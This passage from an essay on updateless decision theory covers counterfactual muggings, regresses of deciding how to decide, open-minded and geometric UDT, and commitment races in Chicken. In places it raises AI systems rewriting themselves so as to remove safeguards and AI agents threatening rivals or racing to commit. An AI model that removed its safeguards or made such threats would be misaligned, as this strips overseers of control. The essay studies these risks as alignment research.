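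If the sandbox reports Tails but stays silent on Heads, an agent that knows this can infer Heads from the silence, just as Bob inferred a High card when Alice hid it. Reporting Tails can therefore be unsafe, even though the agent has nothing to lose when the coin lands Tails.

| Results the sandbox reports | Value if the agent draws conclusions from silence | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $0 | $0 |
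| Heads only | $0 | $0 |
| Tails only | $0 | $450 |
| Neither | $450 | $450 |

To fix this, the reader suggested that when an agent gets nothing useful from a line of thought, it should move on without thinking about why. That would work, but it amounts to telling the agent not to update on getting nothing. In principle, an agent that could follow this instruction could also look at the coin and not update on Heads.

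A sandbox can also release some information without revealing the result. Suppose it never reports Heads, and when Tails is up it reports Tails with probability t. Silence raises the agent's probability of Heads to 1/(2 − t), and the agent still does best to say yes as long as t is below 0.9. If t is 0.8, silence makes Heads 5/6 likely, and saying yes is worth about $83. If the bystander again pays $B for naming the side that is up, the agent names Tails when the sandbox reports it and guesses Heads otherwise, so it is right 90% of the time. It expects 450 + 0.9B dollars in total, compared with 450 + B/2 if the sandbox never reports anything.

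This is close to the 450 + B that an updateless agent gets by looking at the coin, so a sandbox can be quite valuable to an updateful agent. But someone has to choose t using the prior and then make the sandbox keep to it. If the sandbox could reconsider after seeing Heads and ranked its options by the posterior, it would report the coin. Similarly, blind grading works only if someone decides to remove the names before the teacher sees them.

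### Adding earlier selectors

A reader asked Soto why policy selection should have only one early stage. The agent could instead use its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps to choose how to use its beliefs after f(n) steps, and then use those beliefs to choose how to use its beliefs after n steps.

In the earlier example, the inductor prices "even" at 5 cents for its first 100 steps, then at 50 cents until it computes the digit at step 500 and finds it is odd. If f(n) = √n, the agent in problem 100,000 has 18-step beliefs, 316-step beliefs and its full beliefs. With one selector, it chooses a policy using the 316-step beliefs, and it pays Omega. With two selectors, it starts with the 18-step beliefs, which it can use either to choose the policy or to defer that choice to the 316-step beliefs.

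Suppose that after 18 steps the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the later price will be 50 cents. It gives the other 90% to finding a pattern that makes all such digits odd, which would take the price to zero. Its present price of 5 cents is the average of these two prices, weighted by their probabilities.

| Choice after 18 steps | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pay | −$45 |
| Refuse | $0 |
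| Leave the choice to the 316-step beliefs | $45 |

Leaving the choice is worth 10% of $450, because the agent will pay only if the price turns out to be 50 cents. (This assumes that Omega keeps the 316-step beliefs fixed when it imagines a different digit.) The price turns out to be 50 cents, so the agent pays, as it would have with one selector.

In problem 1.6 billion, the extra level changes the agent's decision. The agent now forms its earliest beliefs after 200 steps, when it prices "even" at 50 cents, and its next beliefs after 40,000 steps, when it already knows that the digit is odd. An agent with one selector refuses to pay, but an agent with two selectors can foresee after 200 steps that its later beliefs will include the digit, so it decides to pay and keeps the $450.

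In both problems, the agent's earliest beliefs included a good guess about what it would learn later. If the agent had been sure after 18 steps that the price would stay at 5 cents, it would have refused in problem 100,000 and done worse than with one selector. Soto accepted that extra levels can help in particular cases, and he and Demski used some in their own framework. But he thought each extra level gives more protection against harmful facts while making the earliest selector's decisions sillier.

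The reader would have preferred a method that respects human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because ignoring too many or too few could be a serious mistake. An AI that updates too little might give up control to beings that people don't believe exist, and one that updates too much might miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

### Whether the levels go on forever

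It may seem that every selector needs another selector above it. For an ideal agent, though, extra levels add nothing. Let r₁ be a rule that assigns an act to each piece of information, r₂ a rule that assigns an r₁ to each piece of information, and r₃ a rule that assigns an r₂. An agent that learns i and starts from r₃ ends up doing

r₃(i)(i)(i).

This is one act for each i, so the whole stack is equivalent to a policy. With two coloured lights and two buttons, there are four policies. There are 16 rules for choosing a policy after seeing the colour, and 256 rules for choosing one of those 16, but each rule produces one of the same four patterns of behaviour.

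The best stack by the prior therefore has the same expected value as the best policy, which is $450 in the mugging. The best stack by the posterior after Heads refuses to pay, however many levels it has. An ideal agent needs a standard for ranking its options, but needs to apply that standard only once. This leaves open why it should use that standard, and adding another level won't settle that question.

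A bounded agent is worse off because it has to think at every level, which takes time and can turn up harmful facts. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to compute a distant digit of pi before it meets Omega. It first tries to find out how hard the calculation would be, and while looking for a quick method, it comes across the digit before deciding whether to learn it.

### Deciding how to decide

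Economists and philosophers have discussed a similar regress for decades, mostly as a problem about the cost of thinking. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with Leonard Savage's 1967 complaint that expected utility theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if this costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" An agent that finds it too costly to work out the best act could look for the best way of deciding instead, but working that out is costly too.

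In daily life, people stop deciding how to decide after a few steps. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes it rational to stop where they do. His answer is roughly that a reasoner can stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available acts. This would work well for an agent that already knows Omega will punish it for using the digit, since it can see that more thought would do harm. It doesn't help the agent that came across the digit by accident, because that agent had no warning.

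The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that an intelligent act can't always need intelligent planning beforehand, because the planning would need planning too. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) replies that an infinite regress isn't always an objection. He considers a regress harmless if the recommended decision stays the same from some level on.

His own example, adapted from earlier work with Bernard Walliser, doesn't settle down like this. A firm chooses its output according to the wage it has to pay, and it pays programmers the same wage to calculate the best output. It counts the cost of each calculation only at the next level up. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a wage of $20 and 60 units at $30. A rule that gives both answers costs more to work out than a rule that always gives the same one. The firm can therefore save money by using the rule "always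 make 100" when the wage is $20 and "always make 60" when it is $30. But choosing between these rules according to the wage is again a costly calculation with two possible answers, so the firm has the same reason to replace it at the next level and every level after that.

The firm could end the regress by optimising for a few levels and then keeping whatever rule it had reached. Mongin regards this as bounded rationality, not optimisation. He also accepts that his argument isn't an impossibility theorem and that the result depends on assumptions about costs.

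If thinking uses no resources, the mugging is harmless by Mongin's test whether the agent ranks by its prior or its posterior, because the agent's decision is the same at every level. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either standard.

Lipman proves a more general result about when a regress of this kind can close. An agent has a set of acts, D₀, and is unsure which is best. It can do computations to find out, which gives it a larger set of options, D₁, made up of procedures for computing and then acting. But it may also be unsure how good these procedures are, and it could do further computations about that, which gives it D₂, and so on. Let S be the set of states the agent considers possible, including some that are logically impossible, and let D(S) be the set of all procedures that use computations about S. The regress closes at level α if

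D_α = D(S_α),

where S_α covers all the agent's uncertainty about the procedures in D_α. Every way of reducing that uncertainty is then already one of its options.

The finite levels generally don't lead to such a point, even in the limit. The agent could use a procedure that does a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, without end. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so collecting the options from all of them leaves it out. Lipman therefore continues the sequence using infinite ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, and proves that the regress always closes at some α. He assumes that adding new options doesn't change how the agent sees its old ones. He also limits how many separate parts of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation, though this limit can be infinite.

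The economist building the model goes through these levels, not the agent. Once the regress closes, the economist can consistently describe a bounded agent as choosing whichever procedure seems best to it. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists but doesn't show how to construct it.

"Seems best" here means best given how the agent sees its options before it computes anything. Lipman's agent is therefore rather like an updateless one, which also ranks complete plans by its early beliefs, and it has the same weakness. Lipman takes those early perceptions as given, allows them to be completely wrong, and leaves for later work the question of where an agent's priors should come from.

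### Rules that would choose themselves

An agent might instead stop at a rule that it would choose again when using that rule to compare rules. An updateful agent's rule fails this test because, before Omega tosses the coin, the agent would generally pay up to $450 to become one that pays Omega. Soto thinks only a completely updateless agent can be sure it will never gain from binding itself.

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, studies whether agents that can rewrite themselves would want to. It is concerned with AI systems, because safeguards are of little use if a system has reason to remove them. The paper gives a proof for UDT 1.1, the version that ranks complete policies. For every policy that includes rewriting oneself, for instance to make sure of paying on Heads, another policy leads to the same outward behaviour without rewriting, such as simply paying. Rewriting can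 therefore never be strictly better if policies with the same outward behaviour always have the same expected utility. *Understanding Trust* calls this condition a fairness assumption, and it excludes worlds that reward rewriting for its own sake.

They find this result unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent works out its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to trust later selves whose choices it can't predict. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent because it chooses one act at a time, but it can have good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on each of two tries. It knows which try it is on, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it will press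 red on the other try is above 2/3, it does better to press red now. But on the first try, it could do better still by pressing green and rewriting itself to press green again.

A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such traps. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". In another theorem, the agent only has to know that UDT 1.0 will choose its later acts, not which acts it will choose. But it must value those acts at least as highly as if it knew them, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This theorem also covers only rewrites that change the agent's response to a single observation.

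### Why endorsing itself doesn't vindicate an agent's prior

The expected values in these theorems all come from the agent's own prior, which the theorems don't assume is accurate. Of the two agents who meet Omega after computing an odd digit, one had a prior of 50% for "odd" and the other had a prior of 95%. By the first agent's prior, switching from paying to refusing has an expected cost of $450, while by the second's, switching from refusing to paying has an expected cost of $45. Each would reject the other's policy, although they can't both have had good beliefs about digits of this kind.

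Demski and colleagues call a bounded agent's prior "terrible", because a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. They hope such an agent could still use later information well, and they give a version of the mugging to show how. Omega asks for $10 on Heads and gives $100 on Tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

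As with Diffractor's two bits, what the agent should do depends on whether Omega keeps the practice tosses fixed when it imagines a different result. If it does, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the probability of Heads is above 10/11, as it is after ten Heads in a row (11/12). If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. An updateless agent would make this distinction without abandoning its prior.

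The hope is that a bounded agent could treat the results of its computations in the same way, so that its poor early beliefs matter less. This is still a conjecture. It is hard to say what counts as an observation when the agent is learning by thinking, and Demski's work with Soto didn't lead to a theorem of this kind.

With some priors, an agent would fail even if it used all its evidence. The reader who suggested sandboxes reminded Soto of one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent with an "anti-Laplacian" prior. Laplace's rule gives an event that has happened on k of n occasions a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of happening next time. The anti-Laplacian agent instead uses (n − k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight sunrises in eight days, it gives the next one a probability of 1/10. If someone offers it an even $1 bet, it bets against the sunrise and expects to gain 80 cents. It loses, lowers the probability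 to 1/11, and expects to gain about 82 cents from the next bet.

Soto agreed that an agent with some priors will never learn to behave well, however much it observes. Such an agent also wouldn't switch to Laplace's rule, because its own prior implies that switching would lose money.

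## Revising the prior after learning: open-minded and geometric updatelessness

An agent can't escape a bad prior if it always uses that prior to decide whether to keep it. It might escape if it could use what it learns to revise the prior it judges its policies by. The difficulty is allowing this without making the agent an ordinary updateful one.

### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

Ordinary evidence makes an agent more or less confident in possibilities it already had in mind. In awareness growth, the agent thinks of a possibility to which it had assigned no probability at all. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) describes someone deciding whether to see a film. She knows it will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. It may occur to her that the language could be easy or hard to follow, which splits each of her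 possibilities in two. Or she may realise that the film could be a drama, which wasn't among her possibilities.

Updating in the usual way can't get her to the second realisation. If she gives "thriller" 60% and "comedy" 40%, these add up to 100%, and no evidence about thrillers and comedies will raise "drama" above zero. She has to adopt a new set of probabilities. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the old ratios, so if she gives "drama" 20%, "thriller" falls to 48% and "comedy" to 32%. The rule doesn't determine how much to give "drama". Steele and Stefánsson also argue that it doesn't hold in general, because a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, if it occurs to her that the cinema might be choosing films for a local French class, she should raise the probability of French relative to German.

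Some philosophers think the usual theory can handle such cases. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-all propositions, such as "some other genre". If the filmgoer had assigned that a 20% probability from the start, thinking of dramas would only split up a possibility she already had. A catch-all might make an updateless agent more careful about what it commits to. But the agent can't evaluate a policy in a situation it can't describe, so it still has to decide what to do once it thinks of the specific possibility.

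### Following the plan the agent should have made

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed an answer in *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 LessWrong post. They worried that AI systems might rush to commit themselves before their rivals did, while there was still a lot the systems hadn't thought of.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on ("dare"). Alice loses 10 if both dare, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. The other driver moves first but is a perfect predictor of Alice's policy. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare whatever it did, and dares if she would swerve in response to its daring. A crazy predictor always dares. Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

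| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should choose the second policy if p is above 1/10. But suppose she has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She decides to always dare, because she expects to lose nothing by it. Then she sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that it may be crazy.

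A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and dares as planned, so it crashes if the predictor is crazy. It may also be unable to follow its plan, for instance because it has discovered a rule that forbids the planned act.

An *open-minded* updateless agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with its past actions. Suppose Alice decides that she should have thought the two types equally likely. Always daring is then worth −5 and the other policy −1, so she swerves.

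An updateful agent would also swerve, but it would do so whatever the value of p, because once the predictor has dared, swerving yields −1 and daring yields −10. An open-minded Alice who decides that p should have been 5% will dare, since that policy has an expected payoff of −0.5. She knows that a normal predictor would have swerved, so she is sure she will crash. She accepts the crash because the policy benefits her whenever the predictor is normal.

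Other agents can take advantage of open-mindedness. If Alice would settle on a p above 1/10, a normal predictor can dare to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues therefore describe a third kind of agent, which revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable in this way. In Chicken, that agent keeps daring. If p should have been 1/2, daring does 1 better than swerving against a normal predictor and 9 worse against a crazy one, so it does 4 worse on average.

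They prefer the second kind of agent, even though it is sometimes exploitable. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a probability of 1/2, she would have swerved and lost the same amount to a normal predictor. Her loss therefore comes from the prior she now endorses, so endorsing that prior means accepting the loss.

The open-minded agent may still have reason to become closed-minded. Other agents might find a fixed policy easier to predict, or the agent might fear coming to hold beliefs it now rejects. On this fear, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes Steele and Stefánsson's principle that an agent's present credence should equal the credence it expects to have after any awareness growth it anticipates. An agent that satisfies this principle can't expect its credences to drift in a particular direction, but the principle does little to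 protect Alice, who doesn't anticipate the change.

### Using hindsight to rebuild a prior

Alice is supposed to work out what she should have believed before the game. But she thought of crazy predictors only because she saw the predictor dare, which is also strong evidence that it is crazy. If she lets that evidence affect her answer, p will be close to 1 and she will swerve, as an updateful agent would. To stay updateless, she has to ask what probability she would have assigned to crazy predictors if someone had merely mentioned them before the game.

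That question may not have a clear answer. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its prior. They mention treating every hypothesis as equally likely, but call this unrealistic. The result also depends on how Alice lists the hypotheses. With one normal type and one crazy type, p is 1/2 and she swerves. If she divides the normal type into ten types that all play the same way, p falls to 1/11 and she dares.

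Statisticians face a related problem when they think of a new hypothesis partway through an investigation. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) examines an earlier method for adding such hypotheses and finds that it loses the standard guarantee that the agent's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee fails because the agent could face an endless supply of false hypotheses, each designed to fit the data already collected. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by preventing new hypotheses from gaining credit for old data, and Alice needs a similar safeguard.

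It's harder to see a safeguard for mathematical facts. An agent that has computed the digit in Omega's game and found it odd could claim that its prior should have given "odd" a probability of 100%. It would then refuse to pay, and open-mindedness would have made it updateful about mathematics. Macé and colleagues set logical uncertainty aside, but they want agents to be able to revise a prior after discovering better principles for setting one. Someone would have to show that such a principle doesn't just put the computed answer into the prior.

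### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), argues that an agent should eventually stop acting on some parts of its original prior. In his main example, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent every week that the agent would have given up the $100.

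A fully updateless agent pays forever. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation applies every week, at least if each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however much money it has. Demski expects many people to feel increasingly foolish as they keep paying for the sake of a world that never existed, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Not everyone shares this intuition. One reader said the example was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment, and Demski later agreed that it only persuades people who already have the intuition. He found another example more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards give large rewards to anyone whose policy is updateful. As with No-mega, the agent will refuse Omega even when it is certain it is on Earth.

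Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and that a broad prior will include many strange worlds like the one with the lizards. A reader suggested that worlds rewarding an act might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many cases such possibilities would influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own situation.

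As a remedy, he suggests a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the agent's prior updated on everything it has observed by time t. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but can lag well behind t. This resembles the early stopping point in policy selection, except that f now determines which observations the agent takes into account.

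For example, suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed Heads. It doesn't take this into account until week 10, so it pays for nine weeks and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would always pay, because the prior it used would never include that week's toss. The table shows the totals for one year with a single coin, using the earlier stakes of $100 and $1,000 without discounting later payments.

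| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay for nine weeks | −$900 | +$9,000 | $4,050 |
| Pay every week | −$5,200 | +$52,000 | $23,400 |

According to its original prior, an agent that plans to stop paying after nine weeks would gain $19,350 a year by rewriting itself to keep paying. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection. He answers that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, so the fact that an action looks best by that prior may not be a good reason to take it.

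Demski supports this with a thought experiment about AI. Suppose designers want an AI system to use the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. The system will be able to work out which is correct, but using an even mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The designers would want the system to update on which prior is correct. He thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse.

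### Updating in some problems and not in others

Soto replied in the comments on Demski's post that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, because which beliefs it endorses is itself a fact about the world, and someone could punish the agent for updating on that fact. Demski was willing to assume that no one does this, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly if someone did.

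Demski also thought an agent could get some of both benefits, or "have some cake and eat some too", by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times or a fraction of the time. Soto answered that this is possible only because there are several problems. An agent facing five identical problems can be updateful in some and updateless in others, but in each one it still has to give up one benefit to get the other. Demski replied that the two views were compatible.

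The nine-week policy is worth less than paying every week when judged by the prior, and less than never paying once the agent has seen Heads, so it fails both standards, as Soto would expect. But it limits the loss on Heads to $900 while earning $9,000 on Tails, which is reasonable for an agent that doubts its prior. The agent still has to choose f, and Demski says only that it should grow slowly. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

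Demski also sketched a way to compromise through bargaining. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times, offering $10,000 a visit if the coin lands the right way. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails, rather than the average of the two.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on the losing side | Wealth on the winning side | Product |
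|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent does best to pay twice, assuming that each side would have nothing without an agreement. However, an agent that refused would keep its $500.

### Geometric UDT

Demski turned this idea into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). It uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree, and the rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. For example, if two people get nothing unless they agree on how to split $100, the rule gives each of them $50, because 50 × 50 is larger than the product for any other split.

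In Geometric UDT, the parties are hypotheses. The agent divides its prior P into hypotheses H_i. The fallback, π_b, is the policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses

π\* = argmax over π of ∏ over i of [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)].

Each bracket is the amount by which policy π improves on the fallback if H_i is true.

Demski is motivated by a problem in teaching human values to an AI. Suppose its designers think humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will learn which within seconds of starting. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. An updateless AI will usually make whichever one it learns humans value. But humans might also care what the AI would have made if they had valued the other thing. Diffractor calls such values "nosy neighbors".

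| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

If both worlds count, an updateless system always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies. Geometric UDT prevents this. Its fallback is to make what humans value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Compared with this fallback, always making rainbows gains 100 under the rainbow hypothesis but loses 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The product of these two changes is negative, so the system does better by keeping its fallback.

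A reader objected that if both hypotheses give both worlds equal weight, the system has no reason to find out which hypothesis is true and should make rainbows because they are easier. Demski agreed that this would be right if people really wanted an even mixture. But if the 50% instead expresses doubt about what people want, always making rainbows is a disaster if they want puppies. Geometric UDT avoids this disaster by guaranteeing an outcome at least as good as the fallback, judged by people's true values, provided those values are among the hypotheses.

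The resulting policy is still optimal under some prior. In Demski's terms, the agent acts on a "fair" prior produced by the bargaining instead of its "honest" one. In the example with nosy values, the fair prior assigns rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Under this prior, rainbows and puppies are worth the same on average, so the agent loses nothing by sticking to the fallback.

### How the division changes the answer

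In the original mugging, the updateful fallback is to refuse, which is worth $0. The agent's choice depends on how it divides its prior.

| Division of the prior | Gain from paying | Act |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided hypothesis | $450 | Pays |
| Rain tomorrow / no rain tomorrow | $450 / $450 | Pays |
| Heads / Tails | −$100 / $1,000 | Refuses |

If the agent splits its prior according to how the coin lands, paying makes it worse off on Heads, and no gain on Tails can compensate. Although its prior treats the coin as fair, the agent acts as though Heads had a probability of at least 10/11.

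A Geometric UDT agent can still pay where an updateful agent would refuse, even though it has split its prior by how the coin lands. Suppose Omega plays a second game with the same coin but the sides reversed, so that the agent pays on Tails and wins on Heads. An updateful agent refuses in both games and gets nothing. If a Geometric UDT agent pays in both, it gains $900 whichever way the coin lands. The product of its gains in the two outcomes is then 810,000, so it pays in both.

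The formula needs some repairs. A reader pointed out that two negative gains multiply to a positive product. Taken literally, the formula would rank burning $1,000 whichever way the coin lands, with a product of 1,000,000, above paying in both games. The agent therefore has to rule out policies that do worse than the fallback on any hypothesis.

The number of hypotheses also affects the split. If two hypotheses share $100 and the agent splits one of them into two identical copies that benefit from the same money, maximizing the product of the gains gives the copied side about $67. *Geometric UDT* suggests raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, which brings the split back to $50 for each side. This correction doesn't change the result when the hypotheses are divided by the coin, since paying still loses $100 on Heads.

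Demski regards hypotheses with opposed utilities as a more serious problem. Suppose the agent gives some probability to the hypothesis that paperclips are good and some to the hypothesis that they are equally bad. Any policy that does better than the fallback under one does worse under the other, so a policy that does worse under neither gains nothing under either. The product of the gains across all hypotheses is then zero, and paying in both of Omega's games looks no better than refusing, even though paying does not do worse under any hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback under one without doing worse under another. Demski expects this to be common with machine-learning methods, which consider very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests bargaining only among a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values, but he doesn't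 say how to choose it.

### Who chooses the division

The updateful fallback can also protect the strange possibilities that open-mindedness was supposed to help with. An ordinary updateless agent that gives No-mega a probability of 10% would pay Omega. A Geometric UDT agent with the same prior will refuse if it treats Omega and No-mega as separate hypotheses, because its fallback already earns No-mega's $1,000 and paying would lose that money. It would refuse even if the probability were 0.1%. Lizards who reward updateful policies have the same effect, unless the agent can make up for the lost reward another way. In 2024, Demski hoped that bargaining would let an agent mostly ignore such lizards.

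Chicken gives a similar result. If Alice treats normal and crazy predictors as separate hypotheses, always daring scores 1 more than the fallback under the first and 9 less under the second. So she swerves even if she thinks only 1% of predictors are crazy, whereas the open-minded agent of Macé and colleagues would dare. If she doesn't split her prior, always daring scores 0.9 more than the fallback in expectation, so she dares.

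Choosing a division is therefore much like choosing which facts to update on. The agent must again decide whether to compare its options using its prior, which favours leaving the mugging undivided, or its posterior after Heads, which favours dividing it according to the coin's outcome.

The designers in the rainbow example can still divide the prior sensibly. They know that they might be wrong about human values, so they can divide it according to that uncertainty before they switch the system on. An agent that doesn't know where its prior is likely to be wrong has less information for choosing a division. If it later thinks of a new hypothesis, it will also have to decide whether to give that hypothesis a separate place in the bargaining, and by then it may already know which decision would save it $100.

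## When other agents predict what you will learn and how you will use it

Omega predicts what an agent will do, but it isn't competing with the agent. A rival that can predict the agent will choose its own policy to exploit the way the agent uses information. This makes it much harder for the agent to learn something and then not use it, because it has to convince the rival that it really would ignore what it has learned. If it fails, it has to either give in or ignore the information and accept the resulting loss in the actual world.

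### Chicken between two drivers

Alice's game of Chicken shows the problem. This time she plays against an ordinary driver, Bob, and beating the other driver is worth something. Each cell gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Alice dares | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Suppose Alice sees Bob's move before she chooses. If she is updateful, she will dare when he swerves and swerve when he dares. Bob can foresee this, so he expects −1 from swerving and +1 from daring. He dares, so Alice swerves and gets −1.

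Now suppose Bob knows that Alice will dare no matter what she sees. He expects −10 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he swerves, and Alice gets +1. Soto describes the choice between these two policies as another case of his trade-off. By responding to Bob's move, Alice makes sure they don't crash, but lets Bob control what she does.

### Seeing a move, and being known to respond to it

Alice's loss in the first case depends on what Bob knows about her. To separate the causes of her loss, the table compares three cases in which Alice sees Bob's move with a game in which neither driver can see the other's move. In one equilibrium of that game, each driver dares 10% of the time, so the other expects −0.1 from either option and has no reason to change.

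| What Alice does | What Bob knows | What Bob does | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses without seeing his move | That she can't see it | Dares 10% of the time | −0.1 |
| Sees his move and responds | Nothing about this | Dares 10% of the time | +0.8 |
| Sees his move and responds | That she has seen it and will respond | Dares | −1 |
| Sees his move and dares anyway | That she has seen it and will dare | Swerves | +1 |

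Seeing Bob's move in secret is worth 0.9 to Alice. She dares in the 90% of cases where he swerves and avoids a crash in the rest. She is worse off only when Bob knows that she will see his move and respond to it. In the last row, Bob knows that she has seen his move but expects her to ignore it, so she is not harmed.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the common claim that a player can lose by having more information. The usual examples compare equilibria of two different games, and the other players know which game they are in. Neyman instead places both situations in one larger game of incomplete information. He proves that if only one player's information becomes more detailed, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. The second row of the table is a simple case, since Bob plays as he did when Alice saw nothing.

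The third row is an old puzzle about omniscience. *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983) uses game theory to study how a being with supernatural powers would fare against an ordinary person. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the two play Chicken. The being can predict the person's choice, and the person knows this, so the person dares and the being has to swerve. A commenter on LessWrong's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* wrote that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". Brams counts 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Chicken is one of six in which omniscience leads to this paradox.

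Brams tries to resolve the paradox by letting the players keep changing their moves after their first choices. Both drivers can then settle on swerving if they look far enough ahead. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. The commenter proposed that God would refuse to play Chicken or would change the payoffs.

An ordinary player can get some protection by being impossible to reach, because a threat can't influence someone who never hears it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two parachutists who have landed some distance apart and need to meet. Each would rather the other walked. If one has a radio that can send messages but not receive them, he can announce where he is and stay there. The other can't argue with him, so she has to walk.

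An agent that learns everything first gives up this protection. If Alice wears a blindfold, Bob can see that his daring won't make her swerve. If she takes it off and promises to ignore what she sees, he has to judge whether she means it, which is usually harder to check than a blindfold or a broken radio. He also has good reason to doubt her, because once he has dared, she loses 10 if she keeps her promise and only 1 if she swerves.

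### Commitment races

If a driver can win by committing first, both drivers will want to commit before they know much about each other. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He was writing about agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do so before noticing what the other has done.

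"First" here refers to the order in which an agent learns and chooses, not to clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the other on its own timeline, and gives way to whichever commitments it has learned about when it chooses. Suppose Alice committed last week, after working out what Bob would probably do, and Bob commits today without having thought about Alice. Alice committed earlier by the calendar, but she may already have given way to Bob's commitment.

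Alice can therefore lose by thinking about Bob as well as by watching him. Soto points out that working out what another player might do is a very rough simulation of them, and that even a little basic game theory can reveal something about their strategy.

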